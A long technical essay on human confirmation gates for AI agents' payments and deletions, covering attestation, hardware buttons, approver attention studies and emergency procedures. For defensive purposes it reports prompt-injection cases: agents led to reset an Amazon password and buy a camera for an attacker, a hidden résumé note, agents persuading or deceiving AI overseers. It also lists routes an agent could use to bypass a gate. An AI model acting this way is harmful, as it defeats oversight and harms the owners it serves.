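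An "attested" verdict ties an outcome to a machine in a known state at a roughly known time. It doesn't establish that anyone authorised the action, which Sokolov treats as a separate question to answer from the log. The most revealing case is an action that looks authorised on a machine whose evidence is contested. The verdict also doesn't let an investigator check the outcome by rerunning the model, because a model's output is usually partly random. The investigator still has to trust the chip's maker and the verifier.

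In the firm's case, a gate that fails closed would have refused a contested console, so an investigator would most likely find that the fraudulent payment was authorised and attested. The investigator could then limit the search to mistakes and attacks that leave the evidence intact.

### When the evidence is valid and the payment is wrong

A console may run exactly the program it is supposed to run, and that program may have a flaw. For example, a very long supplier name might push the account number off the bottom of the screen. The hash would still match, because attestation only identifies the program and doesn't check it for flaws. Once somebody finds the flaw, the firm has to install a fixed version and remove the old one from the list of accepted software. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the old version, and it would still pass attestation.

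A compromised console can also present another machine's evidence as its own. It forwards the gate's nonce to a healthy device and returns the evidence that device produces. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the evidence is fresh. Sasaki and colleagues prevent it with a secret that only certain protected programs on the same machine can derive. For a phone, the gate should require the enrolled key to sign the approval and should make sure that any accompanying verdict is about that same phone. If the verdict is tied only to the nonce, a compromised phone could submit a healthy phone's verdict.

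The firm may also have enrolled the wrong device. Attestation keeps out a key that the agent made in software, but an accomplice's phone would pass because it is a certified model running the right app, and the certificate doesn't record who is using it. The firm should enroll the owner's phone before installing the agent, and have the gate treat adding another device as an irreversible action that needs approval on the owner's phone.

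Phone consoles also depend on the vendor. If Google's servers are unreachable, Countersign can't get a verdict from them and the invoice has to wait. A stolen root key would be much worse, because the thief could certify a program as a phone and every gate that trusts Google would accept it. The firm would have some protection if its gate had already pinned the owner's key, since a forged certificate wouldn't let the thief sign with that key. New enrolments would be unsafe until Google replaced the root. Ledger's root key is needed only at enrolment, so an outage at the company wouldn't delay payments.

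The most likely explanation is that the owner believed the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues write that, with Countersign in place, the most a manipulated agent could do is make a request appear on the user's device. But the agent may also have written nearly everything else the owner knows about the payment. It could have summarised the email in which the supplier "changed banks", updated the supplier's entry in the accounts, and left a message that the new account number had been checked. The phone correctly shows $4,800 going to account 40017731, and when the owner looks up the number on the office computer, it matches.

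Attestation can't help with this, because every attested component has worked correctly. The owner needs a source that the agent couldn't have edited. For a new account number, the best source is probably a call to the supplier, using the phone number on an old paper contract rather than the one on the invoice.

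## Hardware confirm lines: a physical signal that software cannot produce

A phone console relies on a large operating system to ensure that the payment on the screen is the one the owner's fingerprint approves. A hardware confirm line replaces most of that software with a switch and a wire. When a person operates the switch, the signal reaches the gate's own circuit without passing through any software that the agent could control.

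If the gate is in another building, the wire can end at a small device that signs a statement of what the person confirmed. The gate's security then depends on the device's key and program as well as the wire.

Every iPhone since the iPhone X has a confirm line of this kind. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside the phone. Apple designed the link so that even software in the kernel can't imitate a press. For example, the owner double-presses the side button to confirm an Apple Pay purchase. The link doesn't protect the prompt, which appears in the phone's ordinary user interface.

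A product that "requires a physical button" may use the press in quite different ways:

| Device | What a press does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security key without a screen | Lets the key make a signature | What the person thought they were approving |
| Hardware wallet | Confirms the text on the wallet's own screen | Whether the person read and understood it |
| Enabling switch on a robot | Lets the motors run while somebody holds it | Which movement the robot makes |

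### A button for deleting the last backup

Suppose the firm wants somebody to press a button before its agent can delete the last backup of a volume. The gate is a small, dedicated computer in the office with a screen and a button. It holds the only key that the storage provider accepts for deletions. A resistor keeps the voltage on the button's wire low, and pressing the button makes it high. The agent runs on a different machine and can only send requests. The timings below are illustrative.

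1. **Request.** The agent asks to delete backup 0412 of volume A. The gate refuses if it is already holding a request, or if the wire is already high.
2. **Store.** The gate saves the exact request, its hash and a deadline 60 seconds away. The agent's processor has no way to write to this memory.
3. **Display.** The gate asks the provider how many backups remain, then shows "Delete backup 0412 of volume A. This is the last backup."
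4. **Press.** The gate accepts only a change from low to high. The wire has to stay low for 50 milliseconds and then high for 50 milliseconds.
5. **Check.** The gate hashes the request it is about to send and compares the result with the stored hash. This guards against a fault in the gate's own software, such as a later message overwriting part of the request.
6. **Release.** The gate marks the stored request as used, sends one deletion to the provider, records the result and clears the store.

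If nobody presses the button before the deadline, the gate clears the store and refuses the request.

Looking for a change, and not just a high voltage, takes care of most simple faults.

| Fault | Signal at the gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody cuts the wire | Stays low | The request expires, and nobody can delete backups until the firm repairs the wire |
| The button sticks after a valid press | Stays high | The approved deletion goes ahead, and the gate refuses the next request |
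| The button was already down | High from the start | The gate refuses the request and reports a fault |
| The contacts bounce, so one press looks like several | Flickers, then stays high | The gate counts one press |
| A second request arrives midway | No change | The gate answers "busy", and the first request stays on the screen |
| The power fails before the press | None | On restart, the gate discards the request |
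| The power fails just after the press | None | The gate finds the request marked as used and asks the provider what happened before doing anything else |

A damaged cable is more dangerous than a cut one because its signal wire can briefly touch a live conductor, raising the voltage from low to high just as a real press would. The usual remedy is a switch with two contacts, one that goes high when somebody presses it and one that goes low. The gate accepts a press only if both change together, so it rejects a change caused by a fault in one wire.

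Timing can also cause a wrong approval. Suppose a harmless request has been on the screen for 59 seconds when the owner reaches for the button. The request expires, the agent immediately asks to delete the last backup, and the owner presses the button a moment later. Every component has worked correctly, but the owner has approved something they never read. To prevent this, the gate can blank the screen for a few seconds after each request and ignore any press until the new text has been visible for at least three seconds.

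An agent could also keep the gate busy by continuously sending harmless requests. That would block real deletions, which is a nuisance but doesn't destroy anything.

### The touch on a security key

The FIDO Alliance's security key specification (2026) calls a touch "evidence of user interaction". When a website requests a login, the computer sends the key a hash of the request. The key allows at least 10 seconds for a touch and signs after receiving it. The signed data includes a user-presence bit, "up", which records whether the key collected the touch.

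Typing the key's PIN on the computer generally doesn't count as presence, because the computer collects the PIN and could enter it without anybody there.

A service has to check the "up" bit because the computer can also request a signature without a touch, as browsers do to find out which credentials a key holds. That signature is valid, but the bit is zero. A gate that verified only the signature would accept actions that nobody had approved.

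The specification has a stricter rule for its most destructive command, which erases every credential on the key. If the key has no screen, the command must arrive within 10 seconds of the key powering up and be followed by a touch, so a person unplugs the key, plugs it back in and touches it. Some keys also require a long touch. This gesture is hard to confuse with an ordinary login, and the firm could reasonably use a similarly unusual one for deleting backups.

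### Physical presence in PCs and Chromebooks

The trusted platform module has a physical-presence signal for commands such as clearing the chip. The Trusted Computing Group's specifications let a manufacturer supply this signal through a hardware pin, but PCs commonly use the startup firmware instead. The operating system stores a request and restarts the machine. The firmware then displays the request and authorises the command after somebody presses a key.

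This works against an agent in the operating system because the operating system isn't running when the prompt appears. It is weaker on a server, where administrators often have a remote-management tool that can send keystrokes during startup. An agent with the password for that tool could pass the physical-presence check remotely. The firmware may also let an administrator switch off the prompt for clearing the chip.

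Chromebooks come closer to the firm's button. Their security chip protects a debugging mode that lets somebody replace the laptop's firmware. Chromium OS's *Physical presence detect state machine* (2017), the chip's code for recognising button presses, has a short sequence of five presses and a long one of nine. In the long sequence, the first five can be quick, but the other four must each come one to five minutes after the previous press. The long sequence therefore takes at least four minutes, presumably to stop somebody who has the laptop only briefly.

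The code handles several of the faults above as the firm's gate does. It ignores a press that comes too early, cancels if the next press comes too late, and returns a "busy" error to a second request. After the last press, it runs the waiting action once and clears it. The accompanying header file, which Android also hosts, specifies that a press should count only after the button has gone down and come back up, so a stuck button never registers.

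According to Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)*, someone can open debugging without the presses by disconnecting the battery, which is also a physical act. Once debugging is open, its user can also enable a "testlab" mode that lets it be opened again without presses, so one approval removes the need for all later ones. The firm's gate should have no such setting, or should let somebody change it only by opening the box.

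### Countersign on a Ledger wallet

Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype also runs on Ledger's hardware wallets, which have their own screen and buttons and on which the agent can't run code. The wallet generates an "endorsement" key inside its secure chip. Apps on the wallet can't read this key, but they can request signatures from Ledger's operating system, and each signature identifies the app that requested it.

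To enrol the wallet, the gate sends a challenge and checks that the key's certificate leads back to Ledger's root key and that the Countersign app signed the challenge. When the agent later asks to delete the backup, approval works as it does on a phone, except that the owner confirms without a fingerprint. The owner presses both buttons together on the Nano X, or holds a finger on the touchscreen on the Flex and Stax.

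On the Flex and Stax, the secure chip reads the touchscreen directly. On the Nano X, a second processor reads the buttons, and the secure chip verifies that processor's software at startup. Breckenridge and colleagues tested the prototype end to end on a Flex. They argue that it requires users to trust less software than the phone version does, because no phone operating system stands between the display and the signature.

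The office button's one advantage is that its wire ends at the gate, so firms don't have to enrol a second device. The wallet is probably still the better choice for most firms, because somebody has already designed its circuits and the owner can take it home.

### Inhibits, enabling switches and the Therac-25

NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements for Payloads Using the Space Transportation System* (1989), written for Space Shuttle cargo, requires "inhibits" on functions that would be hazardous if they started by accident. An inhibit physically interrupts the path between an energy source and a function, as a relay does between a battery and an explosive charge. A function needs two independent inhibits if an accidental start could create a critical hazard, and three if the hazard would be catastrophic. Inhibits are independent only if no single failure can remove more than one of them.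 The device or program that operates an inhibit doesn't count as another inhibit.

Counted this way, the hash, the deadline and the "busy" rule in the firm's gate are one safeguard at most, because one bug in the gate's software could defeat all three. A 48-hour deletion delay at the storage provider would be a second, as long as the gate's key can't shorten it. NASA would not accept either as an inhibit, because neither is a physical interruption, but the test for independence is still useful.

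Some Chromebooks use a screw as a real inhibit. On a model that Chromium calls Bob, the firmware stays write-protected until somebody removes the screw, even if write protection is turned off in software. The firm could get similar protection by keeping a copy of its backup on an unplugged disk, which no command can reach.

ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the three-position enabling switches that operators hold when controlling a robot by hand at close range. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person might do either. The robot also needs a separate command to start moving.

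That separation suits a gate, where the command can come from the agent's request and the permission from a person. Having to hold the switch helps only with slow actions. An owner could let go to stop a disk wipe partway through, but a request to delete a remote backup finishes almost at once.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the standard warning against leaving such protection to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the machine was in the wrong configuration. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One of the software errors behind the overdoses was also in the Therac-20, but there the hardware stopped the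 beam and the only result was blown fuses.

Another overdose came from a counter. The program used a one-byte number to record that it still had to check the position of a part, and it added one to the number on every pass. On every 256th pass, the number rolled over to zero, which meant that no check was needed. If the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, the program skipped the check. A software fault could also make the firm's gate mishandle a genuine press, which is the best reason to want a second safeguard outside the gate.

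### "Hardware-enforced execution finality"

In the September 2026 Internet-Draft *Computation Is Not Authority*, Das proposes a general design that prevents an agent's actions from taking effect until protected hardware approves them. A "protected enforcement domain" first decides whether an action may have authority. A "finality sink", placed where the action would take effect, then verifies that authority again before letting the action through. The authority covers one exact action, works at only one sink and cannot be used by someone who merely copies it.

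The second check is the valuable part of the proposal. It compares the action with the approved one, as the firm's payments gate does, and also rejects any approval the firm has since revoked.

Das also published a working version in Python, which passed all 58 of its tests. The tests changed an approved action's destination, tool or arguments, reused old approvals, and presented approvals to the wrong sink. In one test, exactly one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded. The complete sequence took a median of 0.39 milliseconds.

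These results show that the logic works as written in the cases Das thought of. They are not evidence about hardware, because the working version has none. Both checks and the party holding the authority are ordinary Python objects, and the secret key that stops others from using a copied approval is stored in ordinary memory. Attestation is an input that the test sets to pass or fail, and the industrial controller in the test cases is only a name. Das acknowledges most of this and says the timing must not be quoted as the speed of secure hardware. The timing hardly matters for human confirmation, since a person takes seconds to press a button.

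The working version has no button either. It leaves out several possible extra checks, including human approval. Das's definition of a protected enforcement domain is also broad enough to include a protected operating system service, so a product could follow much of the design without a separate chip or a physical signal. A company that wanted to build on the design should also look at the patents, since Das lists six pending applications and leaves the licensing terms undefined.

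### How a confirm line fails

The simplest failure is that someone presses the button without being able to see the action. If the button has no trusted display, pressing it approves whatever the agent has sent. A screen beside the button helps only if people look at it. The office computer will often show a longer, friendlier explanation written by the agent, and the owner may read that and press the button without looking at the gate. The gate's text therefore has to be large and complete enough that nobody needs the other screen.

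Taping the button down is easy to defeat, since a button that stays down never produces a change from low to high. A motorised finger is harder to defeat, because each of its presses is electrically identical to a person's. The nine-press sequence on a Chromebook would not stop a motorised finger for long. A key switch is better if the owner takes the key away after each use, although a determined employee could leave the key in and use a motor to turn it.

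**One press can release a batch.** With a contactless (NFC) security key, placing the key on a reader counts as the touch. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, this permits one operation and lapses after two minutes. *User Presence (UP) checks and NFC* (My1, 2025), a post on a developers' forum, reports a test of a few such keys, none of which enforced either limit. This was one person's small test, but if it is right, a key left on a reader could sign repeatedly. A gate avoids this by clearing its store after each effect. If the firm wants to delete 40 backups with one press, the gate should hash and display the whole list, as with a batch of payments.

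A confirm line may also end in ordinary software, even if it looks the same from the outside. Many large red desk buttons are USB keyboards with a single key, and an agent that controls the computer can send the same keystroke. Test features can also let software simulate a press. Button code in Chromium's repository includes a build option for simulated buttons, and firmware built with it treats a simulated press like a real one. The unsafe debugging version of the Chromebook press detector has a console command that registers a press. A gate in service must not contain such features. The firm can check by trying to trigger the gate from software before relying on it.

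A 60-second deadline also means the owner has to be in the office when the agent sends a request. The firm can ease this by queueing requests and adding a "show next" button, so that the 60 seconds start only when the owner is standing at the gate. This works for old backups, which can wait until morning, but a wallet or a phone makes more sense for a payment due while the owner is travelling.

Finally, the agent may reach the service by another route, which defeats complete mediation even if the button works. In the draft, Das lists direct API calls, typed commands and browser control among the paths a firm has to close, and concedes that a software library can't prove they are all closed. For the last backup, the list should also include the provider's website, the email account that can reset its password, and any old keys that still work. The agent could also stop paying the storage bill,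 which involves no deletion request for the button to block. The provider may then eventually close the account and delete everything in it.

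## The people who confirm: attention, delay, absence and emergencies

An out-of-band gate helps only if the approver refuses bad requests. With the illustrative figures used earlier, asking an approver about the last backup costs $5 per request and saves $30 if the approver catches half of the bad ones. If the approver catches only one in twenty, asking saves $3, which is less than it costs, so the firm would do better not to ask.

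### What browser warnings showed

Browser makers had this problem long before AI agents. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked past SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome.

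The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. People who ignored an SSL warning usually reached the page they wanted without harm. Of those who clicked past Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. They clicked past the most common kind of error more often and more quickly than any other.

Extra clicks did little to deter people. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. People clicked for an explanation on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so almost nobody is likely to see an account number that a confirmation gate puts behind a "details" link.

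People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. A break restores at least part of the response. People habituate more slowly to warnings that keep changing their appearance, but this works poorly for approval screens, because an owner who doesn't know what a genuine request looks like is easier to fool with a fake one. A milder form of variation is to make deletions always look different from payments.

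### How many bad requests approvers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no data of their own to lose, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, so the true figure for people guarding their own systems may well be higher. Behaviour outside the experiment isn't encouraging, though. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because a perfect reviewer would do the same if nearly all the requests were harmless. The stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.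 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same habit in 80 of 290 reports about agents and files, where users let the agent act without asking to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

People did better in two studies that used everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 60% of the time.

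Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the agent asked to send an auditor a file built from raw invoice rows, although the user had told it to send only summary totals. The recipient and file name looked fine, so nobody could spot the problem from the request alone. Volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, and 76% when shown the original instruction, the relevant history and a sentence stating the combined consequence.

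| Study | Bad requests shown | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, every action approved separately | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1 per session | 14% |

The catch rate was by far the lowest where bad requests were rarest, as habituation would predict, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that habituation was the cause. For example, one of Yan's seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the participants approved, and many of them may have wanted the call made. Still, if one in 1,000 requests at the small firm is bad, bad requests are rarer there than in any of these studies. At a 14% catch rate, asking about the last backup would save about $8, which still covers the $5 cost, but at 5%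 the savings would not cover it.

Better information slowed the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study. Their median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds when the consequence was stated. Stating the consequence also led them to refuse more of the safe requests, 14% instead of 8%. Most of the improvement came from having the facts, because a plain chronological log with the same facts brought the catch rate to 68%. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, although those volunteers decided faster than the ones reading the log. Both groups let through 7 of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

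### An attention budget

Suppose the firm's agent makes 200 requests a day and the owner spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 100 minutes a day, which no owner will keep up for long. If permissions signed in advance cover 95% of the requests, the owner has ten left to check, which takes five minutes.

However, nobody checks the other 190 actions each day. Over 250 working days they add up to 47,500, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, about 48 wrong actions go through, with only the limits in the permission to contain the damage.

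The value of that trade depends on which ten the owner sees. Suppose a mistake in one of the ten costs $10,000 on average, and a mistake in one of the other 190 costs $50. At one error per 1,000 actions, the expected loss is $100 a day from the ten and $9.50 from the rest. An owner who reads all 200 and catches 10% of the errors saves about $11 a day, while one who reads only the ten carefully and catches half saves $50 in a twentieth of the time. Even if the careful owner catches only the 17% that Anthropic measured early in a session, the saving is $17 a day.

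*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth. In practice, there may be few enough irreversible actions for people to review each one carefully. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models as irreversible. About half the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that pays invoices will have a larger share of irreversible actions.

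The firm should choose the ten by possible loss and ignore what the owner usually approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that learned its policy from past approvals would include those the owner gave while tired or rushed. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, documentation for its coding agent Codex, similarly advises that if too many mundane actions need review by an AI reviewer, the sandbox should be changed so that they no longer reach it.

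The firm shouldn't assume that an owner who gets fewer requests will automatically read them better, because one of Yan's results points the other way. A second group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Yan doesn't establish why they were more lenient, but writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is exploratory, and a drop from 18 prompts to 11 is weak evidence about a drop from 200 to ten.

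A firm can estimate how often its owner catches bad requests. The confirmation gate could occasionally show a planted request, such as a real supplier's invoice with a wrong account number, and never carry it out, whatever the owner answers. After 20 of these, the firm would have its own rough catch rate, and the owner would have a reason to expect bad requests.

An owner can also check ten of the 190 automatic payments at random each evening, which takes another five minutes. If a recurring fault affects 5% of the automatic payments, one evening's sample has about a 40% chance of including an example, and a working week's samples have a 92% chance. This comes too late for the payments already made, but it can prevent faulty ones the following week.

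### Two-person approval

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, calls two-person approval "dual authorization". One entry covers privileged commands and any other actions an organisation chooses, and another covers deleting backups, which is the firm's case. NIST presents dual authorisation mainly as protection against insiders, because it stops one dishonest employee from acting alone, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

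Article 14 of the EU AI Act also contains a two-person rule. It applies only to high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as those that recognise faces on camera, so it doesn't require a second person to confirm an agent's payments. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

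Two approvers can catch far more bad requests than one if their mistakes are independent. If each misses 20% of bad requests, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same requests, and the share missed by both can be as high as 20%. The Bybit approvers were close to this worst case because they all relied on one compromised web page. In an intermediate case, if both are misled by the summary 10% of the time and their other misses are independent, both miss about 11%.

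In Anthropic's experiment, human testers and an AI classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Six refusals is a small number, but the lower rate suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

A second approver can also make the first one careless. If each partner relies on the other to check and their miss rates rise from 20% to 40%, an error will get past both of them 16% of the time, which is hardly better than the 20% for one attentive person. The firm can reduce both problems by having one partner check the payment against the order and the other call the supplier about the account number.

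Absence becomes more of a problem too. If each partner is unreachable 5% of the time, at least one of them is missing almost 10% of the time. Adding a third approver and accepting any two approvals reduces the chance of having too few people available to 0.7%. But if the gate sends the request to all three, a bad request gets through whenever any two of them miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time if each person misses 20% of bad requests. The gate should therefore treat a single refusal as final. A bad request then gets through only if the first two people to answer both miss it, which brings the rate back to 4%.

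### Agents that persuade, and approvers that are AI

A harmful request often comes with a convincing explanation. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed any deception and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks.

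Technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Akhawe and Felt had found a hint of this in Firefox, where Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked past 59% of SSL warnings, compared with 33% for Windows users. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked past a slightly smaller share than Windows users did. A firm's IT manager isn't necessarily the best approver.

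Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted people and were easy to check. For a new account number, the gate could show the supplier's phone number from its own records next to the request, so that the person confirming can check with one call without having to look up the number.

Some approvers will prefer to ask another AI. A strong device prevents an agent from approving without the person, but it can't stop a bookkeeper from photographing each request and doing whatever a chatbot recommends. Under Breckenridge and colleagues' definition, that bookkeeper has still seen and approved every request.

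Software companies now offer AI review in their products. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex can let a separate agent, instead of the user, decide whether to allow actions at the edge of the sandbox. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats using its own AI review interrupt the user at all. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. For large numbers of routine actions, AI review is clearly better than review by a tired person.

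But AI reviewers can be persuaded too. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI overseers' approval rates for requests they had grounds to reject rose by 19 percentage points when the requesting agent was told to persuade them, and by 31 points when it was told to deceive them. Part of the increase came from these agents' ability to keep arguing after a rejection. A gate can prevent this by accepting one request in a fixed form and allowing no conversation.

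For irreversible actions, the firm can let an AI reviewer refuse requests but never approve them. Then, even if someone manipulates the reviewer, the firm is at least as well protected as it would be with the person alone, as long as the person doesn't check less carefully because the AI has already checked. The simplest way to prevent the person from relying on the reviewer is to keep its verdict off the approval screen.

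### Whether approval prompts are a security control

Many practitioners have concluded that human approval isn't working as a meaningful safeguard. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues this in *the human in the loop illusion*, citing an earlier Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes this "approval fatigue". The best evidence for this view is probably the catch rate early in a session, when the testers had seen few prompts but still missed about five dangerous commands in six.

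Anthropic also argues that people can oversee an agent without approving each action. Experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This seems sensible for coding, but it doesn't protect a database that an agent can delete in nine seconds or stop a payment that has already gone through.

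The counterargument is that a few well-chosen confirmations work. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can be effective, since people heeded more than three quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, which were rare and nearly always right. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people engage with a decision when they understand it.

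The arguments for and against human confirmation mostly concern different kinds of prompts. The case against it is based on streams of shell commands, whereas an out-of-band gate should present a handful of payments and deletions in plain words. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the case for few confirmations is weaker than it sounds, because none of these studies spent months following approvers who get ten requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate. Until one does, a firm should assume that approvers will catch well under half of bad requests, and should keep its undo windows and spending caps.

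Even an inattentive approver provides some protection, because the agent can act only as fast as the person answers. If each payment needs a fingerprint, for example, the agent can't make a thousand payments while the person is asleep.

### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes, the gate refuses the request. It should record "nobody answered" separately from "a person refused". Thirty timeouts in a month suggest that the deadline is too short or the firm has too few approvers, while thirty refusals suggest that something is wrong with the agent.

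An agent may try to work around either outcome. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Claude Code's auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The firm's gate could similarly pause the agent after three refusals, until somebody checks what it is trying to do.

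Refusing can also do harm. Suppose the firm's storage fills up at 11 p.m., while the owner is asleep, and the agent asks to delete the last backup to make room. If the gate refuses, the firm can't take orders from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m., which costs $2,400. If one such request in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong deletion costs $60,000, letting such a request through costs $60 on average. On those figures, treating silence as approval would look like the better choice.

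Silence should never count as approval for an irreversible action, because an attacker who learns that it does will send every request at 11 p.m. Letting unanswered urgent requests through loses money on average once more than one in 25 of them is wrong ($2,400 ÷ $60,000), and an attacker can easily push the share above that.

An agent can often use a reversible stopgap. The owner could sign permission in advance for the agent to rent up to $20 of extra storage for a night. The agent can safely restore a backup to a new volume, where it won't overwrite newer data, and somebody can compare the two volumes in the morning. It can also freeze outgoing payments without approval if the firm can lift the freeze later. The firm should look for such actions before an emergency, since each one removes a reason to wake the owner.

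A deputy covers ordinary absences, such as a holiday or a long flight. The deputy needs their own enrolled device and key, so that the log shows who approved what. If the owner lends the deputy a phone and PIN instead, the firm loses that record and the deputy gets the owner's full authority.

### Emergency override

In some emergencies no stopgap will do and nobody authorised is awake. NIST's entry on dual authorisation itself tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The usual solution is a "break-glass" procedure, named after the glass over a fire alarm. For the small firm, it could work like this:

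1. The owner enrols an extra device, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a named employee who has no other approval rights.
2. The gate accepts that device only for a short list of actions, such as restoring over a damaged volume. The list leaves out payments to new accounts and deleting the last backup.
3. When the employee uses it, the gate immediately alerts every other approver, asks for a reason and accepts further requests from the device for one hour only.
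4. On the next working day, somebody who didn't use the override compares the reason with what happened. The employee then gets a new sealed envelope.

The agent must not be able to start this procedure, but it may be able to persuade an employee to start it, for example with an alarming message at midnight, which it can easily write. The employee should therefore confirm the emergency from a source the agent can't edit, such as a call from a customer or the hosting company's own status page.

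The review makes people more reluctant to break the seal, because they know they will have to explain it. It also lets the firm see when emergency access has become routine. A firm that opens the envelope every week has too few approvers, or rules that are too strict for its normal work.

### Lost and replaced devices

Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately gave Countersign no way to recover a lost key, because a person could pass any backup to an agent. They suggest that the gate could hold an encrypted copy, but retrieving it would take a procedure much like enrolment. An owner who loses a phone therefore has to enrol another one.

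That makes replacement an obvious method of attack. In one of their experiments, an agent could use the owner's email and a browser but had no password for the owner's Amazon account. An injected message told it to reset the password, and the agent read the code that Amazon emailed. The attack worked at least once against five of the ten models, and in one complete run the agent went on to buy a $500 camera for delivery to the attacker's address. The fallbacks in many push-approval apps, such as a text message or enrolment from a backup, can give an agent a similar way to bypass the app.

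The firm can avoid most of the trouble of a lost phone by enrolling two devices at the start and locking one in a safe. If the phone is lost, the owner uses the second device to approve a replacement, without using email or text messages. If both are lost, the owner has to visit whoever runs the gate and show identification. The gate then notifies every approver and waits three days before accepting the new device. Urgent payments may be late, but the firm can usually explain the delay to a supplier.

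Cancelling a lost device needs to be much faster, because a thief may have the phone and know its PIN. But letting anyone in the firm cancel a device with one call is risky, even though cancelling only removes authority. An attacker who can't get past the owner's phone can report both devices lost and then present a new one. If the office hasn't been able to pay anybody for two days, it will be under pressure to accept the new device immediately, so the three-day wait has to apply in this case too.
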